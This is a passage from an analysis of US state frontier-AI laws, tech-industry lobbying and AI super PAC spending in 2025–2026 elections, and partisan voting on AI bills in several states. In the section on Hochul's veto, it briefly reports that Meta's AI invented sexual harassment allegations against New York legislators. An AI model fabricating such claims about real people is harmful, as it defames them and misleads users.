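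Copying earlier state laws made the later bills cheaper for companies to comply with. Latham & Watkins told clients that compliance programmes built for California and New York should need only modest changes for Illinois. Legislators could also tell colleagues that the provisions already applied elsewhere, as Didech did when he said they "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California" (WAND). Copying explains much about Illinois and Hochul's choice of text, but it doesn't explain SB 53, which had no enacted state law to copy.

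The revenue threshold helped address one of the loudest complaints about SB 1047, that it would hurt start-ups. Anthropic mentioned the exemptions for smaller companies when it endorsed SB 53. But SB 1047 had already excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train, so it would have covered few small companies. The new threshold mainly helps well-funded developers that don't yet have much revenue. The trade associations still objected to SB 53, partly because of the threshold.

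Industry's wish for uniform rules better explains what happened after California acted. Once companies had to comply there, a different law in New York would have cost them more than a matching one. This fits Niedermeyer's testimony about aligned frameworks and the companies' request that the RAISE Act resemble SB 53. Illinois legislators also saw an advantage in uniform rules. According to Dougherty, they estimated that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, enough to set a national standard without Congress.

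However, companies that cared only about uniform state laws would have opposed the Illinois audit requirement, because no other state had one. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Anthropic argued publicly that it would hold every developer to practices that leading companies already followed voluntarily. A company that already pays for safety work has an interest in making its rivals do the same, whatever it believes about the risks.

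The outcomes match developers' positions more closely than trade associations' positions. TechNet or its allies objected to SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while at least one leading developer endorsed each of the two bills that reached a governor in a form the governor would sign, SB 53 and SB 315. That doesn't prove that developers' support led to the signatures, because the companies were also responding to lighter bills.

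### Whether safety was traded away

Winshell (2025) argues in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The comparison of the texts supports the claim that the state dropped these provisions. The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from the other reasons for the cuts, but the committee attributed the September amendments to opponents' concerns.

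The most serious weakness is that companies write their own standards. A developer can loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An Illinois auditor would then test the company against the looser version. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape SB 315, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky.

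Defenders of the laws say that fixed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which would have let the expected precautions change as the science improved.

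Whether the trade was worth making depends on what would have happened otherwise. In California, the alternative was known because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so its stronger duties protected nobody. New York's sponsors had to guess what Hochul would sign. Her concessions show that she would accept stronger terms than those in her first text, but nobody outside the negotiations can know whether she would have accepted a release ban or larger fines.

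The laws may also be easier to strengthen than they were to pass. Illinois added an audit requirement to a template that was less than a year old, and New York's new office can write further rules. Wisor wants the next law to let outside evaluators judge the risks themselves and whether a model is ready for release. That would restore part of what Wiener, Bores and Gounardes gave up, and developers would have to accept something they have so far agreed to only in their own frameworks.

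## Industry lobbying and campaign money

Technology companies or their trade groups lobbied on every American bill compared here, and since 2025 some have also spent heavily on elections. To predict when such efforts succeed, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

A frontier bill imposes costs on a handful of developers, each of which can estimate its losses. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of disaster, but few people would spend their free time campaigning for it. Wilson expected the side with concentrated costs, here the developers, to win most contests of this kind. The exceptions usually involve a policy entrepreneur, who takes the public's side and uses a scandal or crisis to get attention. Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York both played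 that role, though neither had a disaster to point to.

Wilson expected a bargain when a law would hurt some companies and help their rivals, because both sides have a reason to hire lobbyists. The frontier bills fit this fairly well. SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 became law with endorsements from leading developers, though they also required less of companies than SB 1047 did.

Colorado's first law and California's 2024 bill on AI discrimination suggest that covering many kinds of business does not make a bill safer from industry opposition, even though no single industry bears the whole cost. According to KQED, nearly 100 companies opposed the California bill, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drug company Pfizer, and it failed.

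### What companies spend on lobbying

Lobbyists in California must disclose which bills they worked on but not how much they spent on each, so large totals can mislead. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reports that Google spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly total in the state. SB 1047 was before the Assembly and then the governor during those months. But LAist reports that Google paid $9.75 million to two groups that ran ads against bills requiring technology platforms to help pay for journalism. That left less than $1 million for Google's other lobbying, including any on SB 1047.

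The table below gives the main available figures. The state totals come from CalMatters (2025) and City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026). The company figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Tech Policy Press and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cover the trade groups. The federal figures come from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

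| Who | Where and when | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | California, 2024 | About $540 million |
| All industries | New York state and city governments, 2025 | $384.8 million |
| Meta | California, 2025 | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | California, 2025 | More than $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | California, 2025 | More than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | California, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly $140,000, then more than $155,000 |
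| Chamber of Progress and TechNet | California, first half of 2025 | Nearly $200,000 each |
| American Innovators Network | New York, 2025 | Contracts worth more than $250,000 |
| All clients, AI-related work | Federal, 2025 | Almost $130 million |
| 11 technology companies, all issues | Federal, January to March 2026 | $20 million |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending in Sacramento was a tiny share of the state total, and less than many companies spend on a single lawsuit. The amount a company spent also doesn't indicate which side it took. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, spent more than OpenAI in 2025.

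The number of federal lobbyists working on AI has also grown, from 1,311 in 2020 to 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, according to *Generative Influence* by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate power. In New York, Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time in July 2025, the month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025)). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

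Companies put much more into elections. CalMatters found that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent over $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, about as much as the oil and gas industry. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of that, including $20 million it moved into its own political committee.

### Where lobbying can change a bill

A company that can't stop a bill may still be able to soften it in committee, where amendments are technical and few voters read them. Sponsors often invite such changes. Bores told Transformer that he sent the leading AI companies two drafts of the RAISE Act before introducing it, and that some groups replied in detail. He said venture capital groups in California did not reply in detail and later became some of the loudest opponents.

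The public can see what an amendment changed but often can't find out who asked for it. The San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry while he was revising SB 53. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials refused, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

Delaying a law gives opponents time to try again to change it, as happened in Colorado and the EU. New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act moved the start date from March 2026 to January 2027. The rewrite also copied California's loophole for stolen model weights. Senator Andrew Gounardes's office said it had written the original New York rule specifically to close that loophole.

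Once a bill reaches the governor, lobbyists have only one person to persuade. The American Innovators Network, which has backing from Andreessen Horowitz, ran ads against the RAISE Act, with a form letter for New Yorkers to send to Governor Hochul's office. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads that were seen more than six million times. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress also asked Hochul to veto the bill.

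Supporters of the RAISE Act lobbied Hochul too. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, helped organise a letter from more than 150 parents. Both sides also raised money for her re-election. According to New York Times reports cited by the San Francisco Public Press, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October 2025 that brought in nearly $250,000 while his bill awaited her decision. Hochul raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway and from Julie Samuels, who leads the industry group Tech:NYC. The Public Press names Conway as a principal backer of the super PAC Leading the Future, and says that the super PAC and Tech:NYC had both lobbied against the bill.

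The Next Web (2026) reports that the AI industry's central demand is a single national framework. A federal law could override many state laws at once, without a separate fight in each state capital.

### Hochul's veto of an accuracy warning

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed several bills that technology companies disliked. The bills included a one-year ban on building data centres and a ban on using personal data to set retail prices, according to *Big Tech takes a drubbing in Albany* (2026). The companies then pressed Governor Hochul to veto some of the bills.

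On 20 November Governor Hochul vetoed a much milder AI bill, which would have required generative AI systems to display a clear notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Assembly Member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, both Democrats, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including them. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that the legislature passed the bill almost unanimously.

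Hochul objected that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have covered artistic and expressive work that nobody expects to be factual, which she thought might violate federal free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had made a constitutional argument against the bill before the veto. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her on it. Campbell doesn't give their position, but film companies would probably care about the bill's coverage of artistic work.

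The legal objection has some merit. American courts generally let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of rules that attach an official message to art or opinion. The bill did not distinguish between a system that answers medical questions and one that writes song lyrics. However, an exemption for creative tools could have resolved much of the objection, and Hochul could have asked for one before signing, as she had asked for changes to the RAISE Act. Vanel said he believed he had already worked out flexible wording with the industry, and he hoped to reach a compromise with her in 2027.

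Wilson's theory does not easily explain this case, because the warning would have cost companies little, and ChatGPT already displays one. Companies may have feared that the requirement would set a precedent for more demanding labels, or believed that the bill was unconstitutional.

The veto was not especially unusual either. Hochul had just vetoed 21 of the 61 bills she decided on, according to Clark (2026), in *Full list*. Four days after the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell (2026), in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*), so general opposition to AI regulation can't explain her decision.

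### Who funds the super PACs

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Other committees focused on state legislatures. The table's other sources are *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), KERA News (2026), *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (AllSides, 2026) and *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026).

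| Committee or network | Main donors | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Donors include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit | Stronger safeguards |
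| American Technology Excellence Project and a sister committee for California | Meta, $65 million in total | State candidates of both parties who favour the technology industry |
| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | Moderate Democrats in California's legislature |

Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans. Anthropic barred Public First, a nonprofit, from spending its gift on elections, so calling the group Anthropic's super PAC is too simple. But the gift may have let Public First spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

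Donors' views can also differ from their companies' positions. Brockman helped fund a network that wants to override state AI laws, while OpenAI supported SB 315 in Illinois.

### Alex Bores and the 2026 elections

The most expensive fight was over Bores himself, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which is 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

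*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future, which had opposed a law Bores co-authored, was on the winning side and may have helped defeat him, but the seat did not go to an opponent of AI regulation.

An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the super PACs mostly wanted to use the race to warn other candidates about the consequences of taking the wrong side. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict bill and later running for Congress would have noticed the race.

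Many of the ads had little to do with AI. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only in connection with defeating China (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Gober won the nomination, but the group didn't campaign on AI regulation in that ad.

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The table shows how some of their candidates did in November, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

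| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
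| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina, the money itself became a campaign issue when Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats did well across the country, so Graham, Flint and Marques, all Republicans, might have lost anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

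Overall win rates are even less informative. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, reported backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive races. A super PAC can reward allies and raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who would win anyway.

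Technology donors were much more successful in California's legislative races. California Leads spent $17 million, and Grow California, a group funded mainly by cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. At least nine Democrats with business backing won seats, according to Wolffe. In Assembly District 67, outside groups spent $9.2 million to help Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader who had led in her own polls. Briceño blamed the spending for her defeat.

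The spending didn't always succeed there either. Jackie Elward, a progressive with union support, won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco although a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million on her opponent. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that most of the industry's wins came in safe Democratic districts. A race there between two Democrats could still be competitive, and a moderate might vote differently from a progressive on the next AI bill.

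### Whether the money changed the outcomes

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, almost a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and two months after New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, so its money can't have caused either decision. The candidates who won in November 2026 also can't have influenced laws that their predecessors had already passed.

The rewrite of the RAISE Act is the case where lobbying and campaign money most plausibly had an effect. By December 2025, Leading the Future was attacking Bores, trade groups were running ads, and Hochul was preparing for an election. The text she demanded was close to what AI companies had asked for, although 73 of the 79 letters legislators had received supported the bill. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations.

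But Hochul also had an enacted California law to copy and her own stated objection that the bill was too vague. The trade groups that asked for a veto didn't get one. Lobbying probably weakened the final text, but it is unclear how much of the weakening it caused.

Across the bills, industry opposition and vetoes tend to occur together. This could be because lobbyists persuaded governors, or because governors and companies independently noticed the same flaws. Companies may also spend more because they think a governor is already doubtful.

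The same companies have also lost. TechNet objected to the Illinois audit requirement, but it became law anyway. New York's legislature passed its data-centre ban despite strong industry opposition. In late November, Hochul had not yet decided on the bill, but she had imposed a temporary ban of her own.

Counting wins and losses could also miss the largest effect of campaign money, which may be to deter legislators from introducing bills at all. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators worry about a company's war chest even if the company never spends money against them. However, the hostility to data centres in 2026 suggests that politicians can lose votes by taking the industry's money.

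Better records would help researchers tell whether lobbyists changed officials' minds or officials already agreed with them. A record of a governor's private view of a bill before any lobbying, compared with the final decision, would be strong evidence. So would the drafts that companies sent to sponsors, like the wording Meta sent to EU governments. But California's legislature has withheld its correspondence on SB 53, and New York doesn't publish the details of negotiations over chapter amendments.

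A governor's later choices are easier to observe. If Hochul signed another mandatory-notice bill with the same constitutional weakness but no company opposition, her stated reason for the November veto would look less convincing. If Vanel's planned compromise exempts creative tools in 2027 and the trade groups still object, her signature would suggest that she meant what she wrote about free speech, while a second veto would need a different explanation.

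## Party alignment in state legislatures

The super PACs on each side of the AI fight give to both Democrats and Republicans, so their donors evidently don't expect party alone to decide how a legislator votes on AI. In some states, however, party alone has decided votes. In February 2025, Virginia's Senate passed an AI discrimination bill 21 to 19, matching the number of seats each party held. A few months later, the Republican legislature in Texas passed an AI law almost unanimously. Legislators in both states had started from versions of Colorado's 2024 act.

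### Votes on the first AI bills

The earliest systematic evidence comes from before ChatGPT. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) starts with 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. It identifies 32 roll calls on these bills, mostly final votes, with more than 1,700 individual votes in total.

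Two readers sorted the bills into two groups. A bill counted as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI, banned illegal discrimination or promoted equal opportunity. One example was a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition. Most of the other bills, such as a Utah plan for AI partnerships between universities and companies, concerned economic development.

The study then estimated each legislator's chance of voting yes, based on party, position on a liberal–conservative scale, chamber, membership on the committee handling the bill, and economic conditions in the state. The main models also gave each state its own baseline, so a state where most bills pass easily would not distort the comparison.

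On consumer-protection bills, a Democrat had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. Conservative members were less likely to vote yes even after the model accounted for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a clear difference.

A bill whose vote matched these estimates would still pass by consensus, since more than four in five Republicans would support it. Most AI bills that reached a vote at the time passed easily, and the study shows which party their few opponents tended to come from.

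Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes became more partisan over the four years, and by the end were more partisan than the average vote on other subjects. This evidence is weaker because it rests on 32 roll calls spread over four years. There is also a problem with the formula printed in the article, which scores a strict party-line vote as zero, the same as a unanimous one, when applied to the shares of each party voting yes and no. This could be a printing error, and the estimates for individual votes don't depend on the formula.

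The study's data end in August 2022, before any state had voted on a frontier bill. In *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast from the Niskanen Center think tank, Parinandi called the study "already dated" and said the differences between the parties were slight. Parinandi thought Democrats had become more hesitant to regulate because their states were competing for data centres.

The consumer-protection category is also very broad. It includes both a bill about racial bias and one about telling people they are dealing with AI, so the study can't show which kind of protection Republicans disliked.

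### What set off party divisions

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines what legislators were arguing about, using a survey of 129 state legislative offices and the hearings, testimony and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Four things may trigger a party split: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose (such as a notice or a ban), who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it becomes attached to. A bill about police software, for example, can get drawn into the parties' old arguments about policing.

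| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Opened up the algorithms that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Made employers notify applicants and get consent before AI reviewed their video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Made some employers using AI report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
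| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Made insurers test for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Support from some Republicans |

A sponsor can reduce opposition to a bill by dropping a divisive requirement, as happened in Idaho. Representative Chaney, a Republican, first proposed that the state use only risk-assessment tools shown to be free of bias. Opponents denied that the tools were racially biased or called the problem theoretical, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement but kept the transparency requirement, and no legislator voted against the revised bill. The American Bail Coalition also helped the bill. Its members sell bail insurance and stood to lose business if courts used algorithms to release more defendants.

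Jacobson and colleagues conclude that privacy and secrecy in general concern both parties, while racial equity tends to divide them. The cases fit this conclusion, but Chaney's amendment took racial bias out of the argument and also removed a demanding technical test, and Republicans may have objected to either one.

The two Colorado laws are a better comparison because they came from the same legislature a year apart. Racial bias was an issue in both, and the facial recognition law was arguably stricter, since it paused new purchases by police and schools. Even so, some Republicans who had fought the insurance law supported this one. The main difference was in who testified. Ten insurance associations had opposed the insurance bill or asked for large changes. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade group and one from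 the facial recognition company Clearview AI. This suggests that organised opposition from established businesses matters at least as much to Republicans as the subject of discrimination.

The study finds that the parties broadly agreed on AI at first, but that this agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it cost companies little, and Democrats could accept it as a first step towards something stronger. The parties would then divide over the stronger bill, as they began to do in Illinois in 2021. The study also argues that chances for bipartisan laws have narrowed since 2022, but its cases end that year, so this is more a prediction than a finding. It also covers only enacted laws, so it leaves out any bill that party conflict killed.

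### Agreement on risks, disagreement on rules

In the same study's survey, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, about two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

Democratic and Republican legislators differed more on what to do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part, and none were from California or Texas, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

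A larger survey of local officials found much the same pattern. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16, but the narrowing was not statistically significant.

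Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on jobs, surveillance, misinformation and democracy. The only significant differences were small ones on physical health and quality of life, where Republicans were more pessimistic. Republicans supported most of the survey's policy proposals less than Democrats did.

The survey also offers a rough test of whether discrimination is an especially partisan subject. Hatz and colleagues estimated that, on a five-point scale, Republican officials rated bias audits for AI used in hiring about 0.8 points lower than Democrats did, and rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" about 0.6 points lower. The difference between those two gaps is small and well within the margin of error, and the second proposal also mentions fairness. The parties did not differ significantly on stricter data privacy rules.

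These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. They predate every frontier bill and the White House's campaign against state AI laws, and local officials don't vote on state bills. But they suggest that warning legislators about AI may not be enough to win votes from both parties, because many Republicans were already worried about AI and still didn't want formal regulation.

### Virginia's HB 2094

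Virginia's bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It set penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The sponsor, Democrat Michelle Lopes Maldonado, had made it narrower than Colorado's act. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) notes that Virginia's bill set a potentially higher bar for covering a system and included an exception for employers using AI. Another law firm disagreed about employers, advising them to prepare for significant oversight.

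Almost no Republicans supported the narrower text. Two House committees each approved the bill 12 to 10, and the full House passed it 51 to 47 on 4 February 2025. The Senate passed an amended version 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted it 52 to 46 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025).

Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law* describes the House and Senate passage votes as party-line, which makes the gap between the parties 100 points in each chamber. Democrats held 51 House seats, so at least one Republican must have voted yes on 20 February.

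Advocacy groups disliked the Virginia bill almost as much as Republicans did. EPIC wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the bill had so many loopholes that it would have been almost meaningless in practice. Consumer Reports also criticised it. Every Democratic senator voted for it anyway. If legislators had simply followed the groups they usually agree with, some Democrats would probably have voted against it.

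Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March. In *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. He called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and said it would be "especially onerous" for small firms and start-ups without large legal departments. He also predicted that it would reduce jobs and investment in the state.

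Others saw national party politics in Youngkin's veto. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) noted that his reasoning resembled President Trump's order on AI from two months earlier. But Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had made similar complaints about his own state's act, so a governor of either party could have written most of Youngkin's message.

Polis signed Colorado's bill despite his objections and asked for changes, but Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 outright. He could have returned it with amendments, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, and Maldonado had said she was willing to keep improving the bill before it took effect in 2026.

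### Texas's HB 149

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced the Texas bill. His first version built on Colorado's act and was one of the broadest AI proposals in the country, according to *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025). That version would have required companies that used AI to serve the public to document what they were doing.

Capriglione dropped that bill in March 2025, the same month as Youngkin's veto, and introduced HB 149 instead. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reports that the new bill dealt mainly with the state government's use of AI. It also targeted systems that incited crime or discriminated by political viewpoint.

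| | Capriglione's first bill | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Companies must take reasonable care to prevent it | Companies must not use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers | None |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Companies and state agencies | Mainly state agencies |
| Banned uses | Several, including manipulation and social scoring | Several, including encouraging self-harm or crime and producing child sexual abuse material |
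| Supervised testing programme for companies | Yes | Yes |

The change to the discrimination rule was especially important. Suppose a tenant-screening program rejects Black applicants more often than similar white applicants, although nobody designed it to. The first bill would have required the landlord and the developer to look for this problem and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under HB 149, unequal results alone do not prove a violation. The attorney general has to show intent, which is much harder when a company has no duty to test its system or record the results.

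Democrats held more than a third of the seats in each chamber of the Texas legislature, so a nearly unanimous vote means that most of them voted for the weaker bill. They may have done so because the alternative to a ban on AI-made child abuse images was getting nothing. Jacobson and colleagues describe similar reasoning in Illinois, where Democrats seem to have accepted a light rule because a stronger one had little chance.

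The first bill never reached a floor vote, so nobody knows how the parties would have divided on it. Capriglione had reason to expect opposition from the right. Free-market groups were campaigning against bills based on Colorado's act, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "woke AI train". Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Pluribus News that nobody had expected a state like Texas to pass strong AI regulation that year.

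### Discrimination, catastrophic risk and child safety

Pluribus News concluded in March 2025 that Republican and Democratic states might regulate AI differently. Fourteen months later, Colorado's Democratic legislature passed a new law, also by consensus, that dropped the same two requirements Capriglione, a Texas Republican, had dropped: the duty of care against discrimination and the impact assessments.

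| Bill | Main concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Discrimination | Polarized, with a gap of 100 points in the Senate |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Discrimination | Polarized in the House |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Automated decisions about people | Consensus |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Intentional misuse and government AI | Consensus |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | Polarized, with a gap of 68.6 points in the Assembly |
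| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Polarized, with a gap of 63.6 points in the Assembly |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | Consensus |

The widest party split came on a discrimination bill, but each subject has produced both polarized votes and consensus. Republicans voted for the Texas law, which bans discrimination. They object more consistently to making a business responsible for unequal results it didn't intend, and to the testing and paperwork that come with that responsibility, than to the ban itself.

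Colorado's 2026 vote supports this reading, since at least 11 of the 12 Republican senators voted for the lighter law. But the vote doesn't show whether they had disliked the discrimination duty itself or just its cost, because legislators removed both. A vote on a bill that kept the duty but made compliance cheap would distinguish between these explanations.

Bills on catastrophic risk won broad Republican support in the Illinois House but not in the California Assembly. At least 32 of the 40 Republicans in the Illinois House voted for SB 315, since it received 110 votes and Democrats held only 78 seats. In California, most of the Assembly Republicans who voted on SB 53 opposed it, even though it didn't require an audit. Neither the subject of the bills nor a general Republican opposition to new duties on companies explains both results.

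Opposition to the bills may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while several business groups still opposed SB 53 when it reached the Assembly floor. Colorado's insurance and facial recognition laws show a similar contrast. But TechNet objected to both frontier bills, so Republicans in Illinois must have been willing to overlook at least one trade group's objections.

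Child safety is harder to judge from these votes, because none of the seven bills is mainly about children. The best clue comes from Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, which analysed the text of more than 600 state AI bills. Democrats' bills concentrated on oversight and reducing risk, while Republicans' bills were more often about school curricula, safety and harmful content. Bills with sponsors from both parties tended to cover data privacy, the health workforce and administration. Republicans were already writing their own bills on online content, which suggests they have fewer reasons to object to child protection. However, sponsorship is weaker evidence than how both parties vote.

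These votes moderately support the claim that a duty to prevent unintended discrimination divides the parties more than a duty to plan for catastrophes. But the sample is small and mixes four Democratic legislatures with one Republican one. Virginia's Republicans might have opposed a frontier AI bill just as solidly.

### When one party controls the legislature

A party split affects whether a bill passes only if the majority party's margin is narrow. SB 1047 had enough Democratic votes to pass the California Assembly even if every Republican had voted no. HB 2094 would have failed in the Virginia Senate if it had lost two Democratic votes.

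One-party control can also keep disagreement out of floor votes, because legislative leaders rarely hold a vote that would split their own members. In Texas, Capriglione withdrew a bill that some Republicans disliked before it came to a vote, so the only roll calls are the lopsided ones on HB 149. Connecticut's heavily Democratic House never voted on the state's version of the Colorado bill. Floor votes alone therefore show little of the conflict in either state.

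The governor's party matters more when a bill passes narrowly. Overriding a veto in Virginia takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a party with 51 of the 100 House seats can't do it alone. The House sustained Governor Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 on 2 April 2025. The bill was one of 157 he vetoed that session, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025).

A year later, Virginia had a Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, as well as a Democratic legislature, and the number of vetoes fell to eight. But Spanberger also recommended amendments to 180 bills, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2026). A governor from the majority party can object as often as one from the opposing party and still expect legislators to negotiate.

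Kim found that AI bills across the country were significantly more likely to pass when the sponsor belonged to the party that controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. Wiener had that advantage in California for both SB 1047 and SB 53, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

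## Federal pressure on state AI laws

In 2024, state legislators argued mostly about what to require of AI companies, although OpenAI and Representative Zoe Lofgren already wanted the federal government to handle frontier safety. In 2025, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Many Republicans in state government objected, including some who had little interest in strict AI rules.

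### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the US House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, but a budget bill can pass by a simple majority, so Republicans could have enacted the moratorium without any Democratic votes.

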